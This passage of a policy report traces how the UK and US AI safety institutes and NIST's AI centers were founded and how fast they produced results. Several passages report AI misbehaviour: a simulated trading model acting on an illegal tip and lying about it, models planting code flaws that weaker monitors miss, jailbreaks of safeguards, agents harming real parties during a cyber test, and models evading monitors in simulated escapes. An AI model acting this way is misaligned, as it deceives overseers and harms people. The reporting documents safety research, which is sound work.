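Deciding what the centers would do took longer. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its outside advisers that it was still designing the pilot projects. The first project NIST named, on 4 August, is the manufacturing center's effort to use AI to raise production of civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. NIST named this project at most seven and a half months after the centers were announced. In 2025 NIST saved time on the contract but then spent much of that time defining the work, whereas in 2014 it had written the first task descriptions before it chose MITRE.

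The order is only partly an example of AI testing. NIST expected the centers to develop "technology evaluations" as well as new tools, but the critical infrastructure center's main job is to develop AI agents that detect and repair attacks. NIST didn't ask that center to judge whether companies' models are safe to release.

NIST did not name the legal instrument for the manufacturing center, which presumably accounts for the other half of the $20 million. If that money also went through the cybersecurity FFRDC, the work would be harder to fit within the FFRDC's mission. The ban on quantity production would also apply, so the manufacturing center would have to help drone makers expand rather than make drones itself.

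If NIST had proposed a new FFRDC, outsiders would have had 90 days to comment on the plan. In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio complained that technologists too often build centers like NIST's for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. NIST had talked to industry contacts while choosing its projects, but it had no duty to publish their views or answer them.

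### The quantum center, 2026

The public part of founding the Quantum Manufacturing Engineering Center, from plan to agreement, took 12 days. Wilson (2026) wrote in *Quantum Information Science and Technology Update*, slides for a meeting on 17 June, that NIST was establishing the center with a private partner it would name soon. On 29 June NIST announced its agreement with SRI International, a nonprofit research organization, and planned to invest an initial $20 million.

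NIST called the arrangement an agreement but did not specify its legal form. It was probably not just a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and know-how with a partner but does not let it pay the partner. NIST had used that kind of agreement when it chose SRI to lead a consortium of quantum companies.

Another option is an "other transaction," the legal term for an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Most of the FAR does not apply to it. NIST chose this form in a funding notice for a new Manufacturing USA institute, and barred FFRDCs from applying. NIST evidently uses several kinds of agreement for what it calls centers or institutes, so the name does not reliably indicate which rules apply.

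NIST set numerical targets for the quantum center in place of an FFRDC's mission statement. The center must find at least five promising development opportunities, halve the time needed to make new or updated components, and show that production can grow fiftyfold. It must also cut the size, weight, power use or cost of components by a factor of ten. NIST excluded basic research and new facilities, so the center did not have to wait for construction.

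SRI could also draw on the consortium, which it has managed since 2019 and which had 250 members by June 2026. SRI chose to start with lasers and cryostats, the refrigerators that keep quantum devices extremely cold. It hoped to make components easier to manufacture within three years. SRI did not name a first project when it announced the agreement, so the time from announcement to first work is unknown.

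### Changing a center's mission

A sponsor that gives an existing FFRDC a new basic mission must again meet the ten founding conditions and the 90-day notice requirement. It can still save time because it already has an operator.

If NIST wanted its cybersecurity FFRDC to test AI models for all kinds of danger, it would have to show that existing sources could not do the work effectively. The most obvious existing source would be the US institute, which is also part of NIST. NIST might argue that the institute could not hire enough specialists or handle enough tests.

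Sponsors have a reason to describe a change as something smaller than founding a new FFRDC, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it refocused its study center in 2015. That is the closest case with known dates. It took at least 570 days, but the department also held a new competition. If it had kept the same operator, it might have needed only a few months.

An agency can also take over a whole center if its sponsor no longer wants it. Before ending its sponsorship, a sponsor must offer the agencies that use the center a chance to take over as sponsor. The FAR requires a justification for the transfer but does not list it among the actions that need a 90-day notice. An agency that kept the center's mission could probably avoid the notice, but another agency would first have to give up a suitable center.

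### What an agency gives up

| | New FFRDC | Order from an existing FFRDC | Agreement with a nonprofit | Existing FFRDC with a new mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Written for the sponsor's need | The work must fit the center's mission | Whatever the parties agree | New, but other work may continue |
| Access to sensitive government and supplier data | Part of the center's status | Part of the center's status | The parties must arrange it | Part of the center's status |
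| Term | Up to five years, renewable | One year for NIST's AI order | Depends on the agreement | Up to five years, renewable |
| Minimum public notice | 90 days | None | None | 90 days |

An agency that only orders work from a center has little influence over the center's priorities. The sponsor can also cut off the agency's orders, as some sponsors did to the State Department, or let the agreement with the operator lapse. NIST did not face this risk with its AI order because NIST sponsors the center.

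An FFRDC's special access matters less for testing AI models than for many other subjects, because FFRDC status gives a center no right to a developer's unreleased model. The developer has to agree to share it, as several have done with the US institute. An outside tester without FFRDC status could sign similar agreements, although it would need separate permission to use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks.

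The largest drawback of this approach may be its short term. The FAR encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff and keeps them familiar with the sponsor's needs. NIST described the work of both AI centers as two-year sprints, and MITRE's Brian Abe told CyberScoop that he wanted a large impact within three years, but NIST's order for the critical infrastructure center covered only one year. NIST would have to extend it or place another order to complete the two years. MITRE can move people between its many contracts, so a gap would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a small testing organization with one client.

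### Timetables in proposals for an AI evaluation center

A bill dated 22 June 2026 (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days after enactment to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The center would measure the risks of AI systems, including those to national and economic security.

Sixty days is realistic for a unit inside NIST. The agency announced and opened its cybersecurity host center on the same day in 2012, and the US institute already does similar work, so Commerce might need little more than an order with the new name and duties. Sixty days would be far too short for an FFRDC, even one required by law. The Homeland Security Institute took 515 days, and in every competition with known dates, getting from the request for proposals to the award alone took at least 95 days.

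*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh object to the current practice, in which a developer tests its own models or picks the firm that does.

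None of the dated cases has this form. An FFRDC could carry out the audits if its sponsoring agreement allowed private clients, but the clearinghouse would also have to write accreditation standards, approve auditors and collect fees. The proposal calls for Congress to act, so the time to pass a law would come first. After Congress ordered the Homeland Security Institute, the new department took 289 days just to approach possible operators. A clearinghouse built from scratch would probably need at least that long before its first audit, unless Congress gave the work to an agency that already had the staff.

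## The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, 2023

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI) 192 days after announcing funding for the taskforce that became it. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. On 2 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into AISI. The United States also announced an institute at the summit.

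The institute opened with a chair, a research team and experiments to present because the same people had already been working for months under the institute's earlier names. It published its first results 99 days after the launch, and these covered work done before it opened.

### From taskforce to institute

| Date | Step | Days from 24 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce in a review of security and foreign policy | 24 to 54 before |
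| 24 April 2023 | The Prime Minister and Technology Secretary announce £100 million for it | 0 |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair | 55 |
| 7 September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report | 136 |
| 26 October 2023 | The Prime Minister announces an AI Safety Institute | 185 |
| 30 October 2023 | Second progress report | 189 |
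| 2 November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the institute | 192 |
| 5 February 2024 | Third progress report | 287 |
| 9 February 2024 | The institute publishes its first evaluation results | 291 |
| 20 May 2024 | Fourth progress report and first technical results from testing since the launch | 392 |
| 19 November 2024 | First published evaluation of a model before its release | 575 |

The government has given two dates for the taskforce's announcement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce and then the institute, gave April 2023 in its launch paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). But the UK government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, says ministers had announced the taskforce a month earlier, in the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023). By the definition used for the FFRDCs, March is the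 start date, so the founding took 216 to 246 days.

The taskforce's original purpose was to build British capability in foundation models. In early 2023 Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer of the telecoms company BT, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and risked falling behind, Tech Monitor reported. The April plan was a response to that concern. Under it, the taskforce was to spend its money on infrastructure and on purchases for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted the models to be safe and reliable mainly so that people would adopt them.

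The government put more emphasis on safety after it decided to host the summit. When it named Hogarth in June, it made safety research a key focus for the coming months. In September the taskforce changed its name to reflect its work on the risks of "frontier" (most advanced) models. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, the government still expected the taskforce to do its original jobs of strengthening British AI capability and finding public-sector uses for AI. The two lines of work separated only in November, when the research team became the institute and the rest stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

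The British government announced the taskforce's new emphasis in a progress report. The sponsor of an FFRDC would have had to repeat the founding procedure to make such a change.

### Why the government could move quickly

The taskforce had money early and never had to find its own funding or build its own administration. It was legally part of DSIT, so the department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, answered for its spending, and its costs went into the department's ordinary accounts. Hogarth called it a start-up inside government, but the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) acknowledged in its first progress report that its spending was under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's.

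The taskforce had unusual access to ministers. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce was modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth would have the same "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. The Prime Minister also released Ollie Ilott, who had run his domestic private office, to direct the taskforce's civil servants.

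Choosing one person is much quicker than choosing an FFRDC operator. The government named Hogarth as chair 55 days after it announced the funding, about as long as bidders for NIST's cybersecurity center had just to write their proposals. His investments in the industry he would be examining posed the kind of conflict of interest that FFRDC rules are meant to prevent. To address this, he agreed to conditions that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

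Pay does not seem to have been one of the advantages. Hogarth mentioned no special salary scale in his four progress reports. In the second, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and conceded that it could not match companies' pay. Hogarth instead recruited on the mission of building the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The department's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving applied to new staff.

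The terms of employment were flexible. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research before the summit and returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways of governing new technology, joined on secondment. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, had paused his doctorate to work there.

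Much of the other expertise came from outside organizations. By 30 October the taskforce had 11 partners, including the security firm Trail of Bits, the testing nonprofit ARC Evals and RAND. The taskforce could use them for particular projects without deciding which one should run the whole institute. In the American procedure, choosing an operator and preparing for that choice took most of the time.

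The summit also set a deadline that the government could not easily move. Hogarth counted the weeks until the summit in his first report, and the taskforce promised to present research on the opening day.

### Staff and computing

Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI. He did not give a headcount until February 2024.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organizations |
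|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | Not given |
| 7 September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 years | At least 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 |
| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | Not given |

In February the average researcher had about seven years of experience. If that was also true earlier, the taskforce had around seven researchers in September and 20 at the end of October. These are rough estimates, and the real numbers may have been lower, because a few senior academics can add many years to the total experience. The measure also doesn't separate full-time employees from professors who keep another job.

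By any reading of these figures, the team more than doubled in the seven weeks before the summit, and then grew slowly. Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years of experience just before the launch, and his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), gave 168 three months later. By then some early recruits had left, including Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. People on loan or part-time terms can start quickly but can also leave quickly. Hogarth had announced Chowdhury's arrival on 30 October, and 98 days later he wrote that they would find other ways of collaborating, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects.

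The institute replaced them with more established researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, left to become a research director at the institute. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took a similar post. Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

Computing power took longer to secure than staff. In September 2023 the taskforce relied on the Prime Minister's data science team for the computers its researchers needed to adapt models and study their inner workings. In October it reported that it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer with thousands of specialized chips that Bristol had not yet built. In the launch paper, the government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, the national computing program that would include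 Isambard-AI, but when the institute opened it had only a much smaller computer to use.

It could start work anyway, because much of its early research consisted of putting questions to models that companies were already running.

### How long the first results took

Britain founded its institute within months, counting from any reasonable start date. It did so seven days after the Prime Minister announced an institute, 137 days after the chair's appointment, 192 after the funding and at most 246 after the March review. The seven-day figure is useless as a guide for anyone else because it leaves out all the preparation.

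The date of the first results is less clear. AISI first published evaluation findings in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) on 9 February 2024, 291 days after the funding announcement. Nearly all the findings came from demonstrations that the taskforce and its partners had prepared for the summit.

Some of the research was the government's own:

- Staff tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
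- They worked with the AI company Faculty to get around the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful tasks. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
- They gave a model profiles of teenagers and asked for career advice. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents and interests in French and history, and 13% of the time when the parents were less well off.

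Partners did most of the work on other parts. ARC Evals, by then called METR, contributed an example in which an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, attempted an email scam. The agent researched its target well but failed to complete the scam. Apollo Research, another nonprofit, built a simulated trading firm in which a model acted on an illegal tip 70% of the time and often lied about it afterwards. Redwood Research tested whether a weaker model could catch flaws that a stronger one had deliberately put into code, and the weaker model missed about half.

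The institute wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust evaluations. Experts at Trail of Bits judged that models might help novices with some stages of a cyberattack, but they did not compare this with what novices could do without a model. Apollo's simulation was a single example, so it cannot show how often models would behave this way in real use. The February publication counts as a first result, but a limited one, and it reflects the taskforce's six months of work more than the institute's first three months.

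On 20 May 2024, the institute published the first technical results from its testing since the launch. In April it had tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act as agents. One of the cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Grading is automatic because each challenge has one correct answer. Existing challenges may have been in the models' training data, so AISI (2024) had experts write ten new ones and keep them private. It gave the models the tools a human player would have, such as a command line and a way to run code.

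According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the models did well in some fields and struggled in others, and even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. The institute had also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, which other governments and some AI developers later adopted.

These results came 392 days after the funding announcement and 200 days after the launch. Preparing the tests probably took most of those 200 days. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that building its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours.

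Publication dates also miss work that the institute kept private. Hogarth reported on 5 February 2024 that staff had started testing companies' models before release, so this work began within 95 days of the launch. But the first such evaluation on AISI's list of publications, a test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, is dated 19 November 2024. By then the British institute had evaluated 16 models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) counts its evaluations from November 2023, the month the institute opened.

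### Access by consent and no founding law

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. By June 2023, companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access. At the end of October the taskforce was still working with them to secure it, and the launch paper said only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute. At the summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and testing had begun by February 2024. It therefore took up to 232 days to get from the promise to testing, longer than it took to found the institute.

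An FFRDC would have had the same difficulty. The government answered that voluntary cooperation worked. By November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all taken part in tests, and 16 companies had signed commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, to assess and manage the risks of their systems. This is a reasonable reply for companies that cooperate, but it doesn't deal with companies that refuse or withdraw.

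Dependence on companies may also affect what the public learns. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024) reported that the institute declined to reveal which companies' models it had tested for its May results. The institute said it had to keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and that it would publish a selection of results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. Neither reason clearly justifies withholding the names of models that were already on sale.

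The institute also had less authority than its launch suggested. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, and companies alone decide what to release. In February 2024 it said it could not test every released model, so it chose which to examine by estimating their risk from the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

The government set up the institute without an act of Parliament. The launch paper called it a permanent institution but promised funding for the rest of the decade only if the institute showed that it still needed the money. Ilott and Leung, who ran the institute, reported in November 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. In effect, they agreed with the criticism, arguing that the change would make it clear to AI developers how they should work with the institute and would help give it the power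 and independence it needed.

Two years later, AISI's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT, which is a unit of the department and not a separate legal body. That description now seems out of date, because the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

### The institute in late 2026

The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. In November 2026, the examples of research areas on the institute's website included cyberattacks, safeguards, the control of AI agents and the influence of AI on people's views. They did not include bias, which was one of the subjects of the results published in February 2024.

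AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes its research team more than three times as large as in May 2024. It has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants. Hogarth is still chair. The director is Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI and at least the third person to hold the post since 2023. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

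The institute kept its direct access to the Prime Minister after the change of government. It wrote to Andy Burnham, the current Prime Minister, on 29 November 2026, and the government published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AISI, 2026) the next day. Burnham read from it to a committee of MPs on the day it was published (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). In the passage he read, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go.

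In August 2026 the institute disclosed a serious accident in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. These changes allowed it to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

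On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what that reasoning shows. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. In the paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. They had tracked those properties through the institute's pre-release tests, which are still voluntary for companies.

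## The United States AI Safety Institute, from 2023

The American government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute published its first test of an AI model 384 days later. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, placed the institute in NIST, which had founded the cybersecurity FFRDC nine years earlier.

Raimondo announced the US institute before it had a director, a budget or testers, whereas Britain already had a research team at work when it opened its own. NIST did have some researchers working on AI, who had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. One of them, Elham Tabassi, became the institute's chief technology officer.

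### From announcement to first test

| Date | Step | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Commerce announces the institute | 0 |
| 7 February 2024 | Commerce names Elizabeth Kelly as director | 98 |
| 8 February 2024 | Commerce announces a consortium of more than 200 outside organizations | 99 |
| March 2024 | Congress provides the first money for it | 121 to 151 |
| 16 April 2024 | Commerce names five more leaders | 167 |
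| 26 July 2024 | The institute publishes draft guidance for AI developers | 268 |
| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements | 302 |
| 19 November 2024 | The institute publishes its first test of a model | 384 |

The opening date is uncertain. On 1 November Commerce announced that it would establish the institute, and the think tank IFP gives 2023 as the year of its founding. If the announcement counts as the opening, the founding took zero days. A more cautious choice is the day Kelly became director, 98 days after the announcement. That is close to the 90 days that the notice rule alone would require for a new FFRDC.

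The institute's first published product was the draft guidance of July 2024, so its first result came 268 days after the announcement. The guidance advised developers on how to reduce the risk that people misuse their models. Staff could write it without access to anything secret, so it is weaker evidence of testing capacity than the November evaluation.

The institute needed a company's permission for its first published evaluation. It waited 302 days for agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, 79% of the time to publication, and published the results 82 days later. Staff tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, so they did the work within 54 days of the agreement.

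The British institute was a partner in the test and had far more experience by then, which probably helped. The two institutes covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. When the American testers used publicly known tricks to get around the safeguards, in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused.

### Money and staff

Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, allowing NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. Until then, NIST presumably paid any costs from money it already had.

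| Fiscal year | Money for the institute |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million, plus part of a $10 million loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus the rest of the loan |
| 2027 (President's request) | $27 million |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. IFP, which supplies most of these figures, puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, gives the funding level for the first two years. The British institute's budget is more than five times the American institute's.

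A budget of this size limits the number of staff. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The actual number of staff must have been lower, unless other agencies or universities were paying some of them.

NIST was poorly placed to make up the difference. The law that gave the institute its first money also cut NIST's total budget by roughly a tenth. In 2023, a National Academies panel had reported that most of the agency's buildings fell short of the department's standards. Poor buildings matter less for testing software than for running precision instruments, but repairs compete for the same money. After the change of administration, members of Congress objected to a proposed $325 million cut to NIST, according to PYMNTS.

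NIST's leaders had some room to help the institute. IFP estimates that roughly 70% of the account that pays for the agency's laboratories, which totals about $1.1 billion, is flexible. If that is right, the institute's small size and budget were partly NIST's own choice.

### Hiring under federal rules

The institute competed with AI companies for staff. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025. NIST can pay a limited number of senior scientists more, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the overall federal ceiling at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer. The think tank, which is close to President Trump, also called federal hiring slow and bureaucratic.

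An agency can also bring people in without a normal appointment. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments. Other federal agencies can also lend it employees without charge. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to come as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit organizations. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* dates that call to 19 December 2025, more than two years after the institute was announced.

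IFP doubts that borrowed staff could support even a limited version of the institute, which it thinks would need $26 million a year. It estimates that everything the government has asked the institute to do would cost $84 million. Both estimates rest on interviews with testing organizations and on staffing at similar bodies, and IFP advocates a larger institute, so the higher one is best read as an argument for expansion. The lower one has more support, because the administration's 2027 request is within $1 million of it.

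### The new name and mission of June 2025

President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before Raimondo's announcement, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, though Kelly left in February 2025.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its June announcements, NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would remain inside the agency and would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, reported that the center would also write guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers.

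Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The next day, Carvao (2025) argued that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory, because it promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Chris MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, saw its core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

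Both were largely right. The institute kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and it gained a larger role in examining foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By March 2026 its chief of staff was describing five areas of focus to NIST's advisers, none with the word "safety" in its name: adoption of AI in the economy, the international environment for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

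The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute 17 tasks, but Congress left its appropriation at up to $10 million. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a hearing in January 2026 that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources."

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, but he was out within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a department official said the department had decided to go in another direction. Her sources said the switch happened while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork.

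MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarizes a different account from the *Washington Post*, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since Commerce gave no reason for its change of direction.

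His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, which operates NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said both sides had always understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June, also became acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Commerce expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. In early September Raman was still leading both organizations, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a newsletter of the American National Standards Institute.

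### Who tests, and who may publish

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave part of the government's testing of advanced AI to other agencies. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models were powerful enough to need special treatment. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

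The institute's remit covers only unclassified evaluations, so in principle the two kinds of work could coexist. But a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

Two members of Congress objected. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute keep working with the NSA and publish its findings where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why the institute had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements from public view, and why its evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The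 AI Action Plan had specifically asked for that research.

The institute published two assessments after the reported order to stop, so the restriction was either narrower than the first reports suggested or did not last. One covered GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The other was a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, published in July with the British institute. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

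The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how much faster the institute had become. The assessment came out in the same month as the model, whereas the first joint test took more than a year, starting from nothing. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and no company had to grant access.

### A third name, autumn 2026

NIST pages now call the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows from a decision by President Trump, who had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. He told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that American documents would use "super intelligence" instead, and a week later he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

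The order directs the executive branch to use the new term, as far as the law permits, and not to acknowledge the old one (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. In the order it means all AI, so the institute's new name does not indicate a narrower or more futuristic mission.

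The renaming probably took place in the four weeks after the order, though the exact date is hard to determine. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. By 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the institute as recently renamed. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

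### Recent work

The institute's first benchmark with an outside company came out on 28 October 2026. DualChem, which it developed with the data company Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, that someone could ask for either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognize and refuse.

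Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worrying for safety, models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, so the benchmark took about 20 months. They used a cooperative research and development agreement, which avoids a procurement. Producing this one result still took longer than founding NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC, perhaps partly because experts had to write the questions and reviewers with doctorates had to check them.

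On 24 November 2026 the institute published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the help an AI model gives people beyond what they could already do. It is central to judging dangerous capabilities, because a model that explains how to make a toxin adds little danger if a novice could find the same explanation with a search engine. To measure uplift, testers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not, which is slower and more expensive than questioning the model.

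The comment period is 90 days, which is one reason the institute's guidance takes months to become final even when staff write it quickly.

### The attempt to put it into law

Congress has not passed a law establishing the institute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would do so, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the debate, which was mostly about money.

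The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate law. The annual amount is below the $27 million the President requested for 2027. Obernolte himself called it insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding level later.

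After committee approval, the bill needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and in June Obernolte was still talking about getting it ready for the House floor. He was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the institute's legal status with limits on state AI laws. Adding the institute to that package could improve its chance of a vote, but would tie an uncontroversial idea to a very controversial one.

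The bill would give the institute its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The renaming order applies only as far as the law permits, so "AI" would presumably return to the official title if Congress passed the bill unchanged.

### Whether speed costs durability

The government created the institute by announcement and could change it the same way. Commerce announced a new name and mission in June 2025 without consulting the public or Congress. In April 2026 it replaced a director within days, and that June the White House gave part of the institute's field to other agencies by order. The sponsor of an FFRDC must give 90 days' notice before changing the center's basic purpose.

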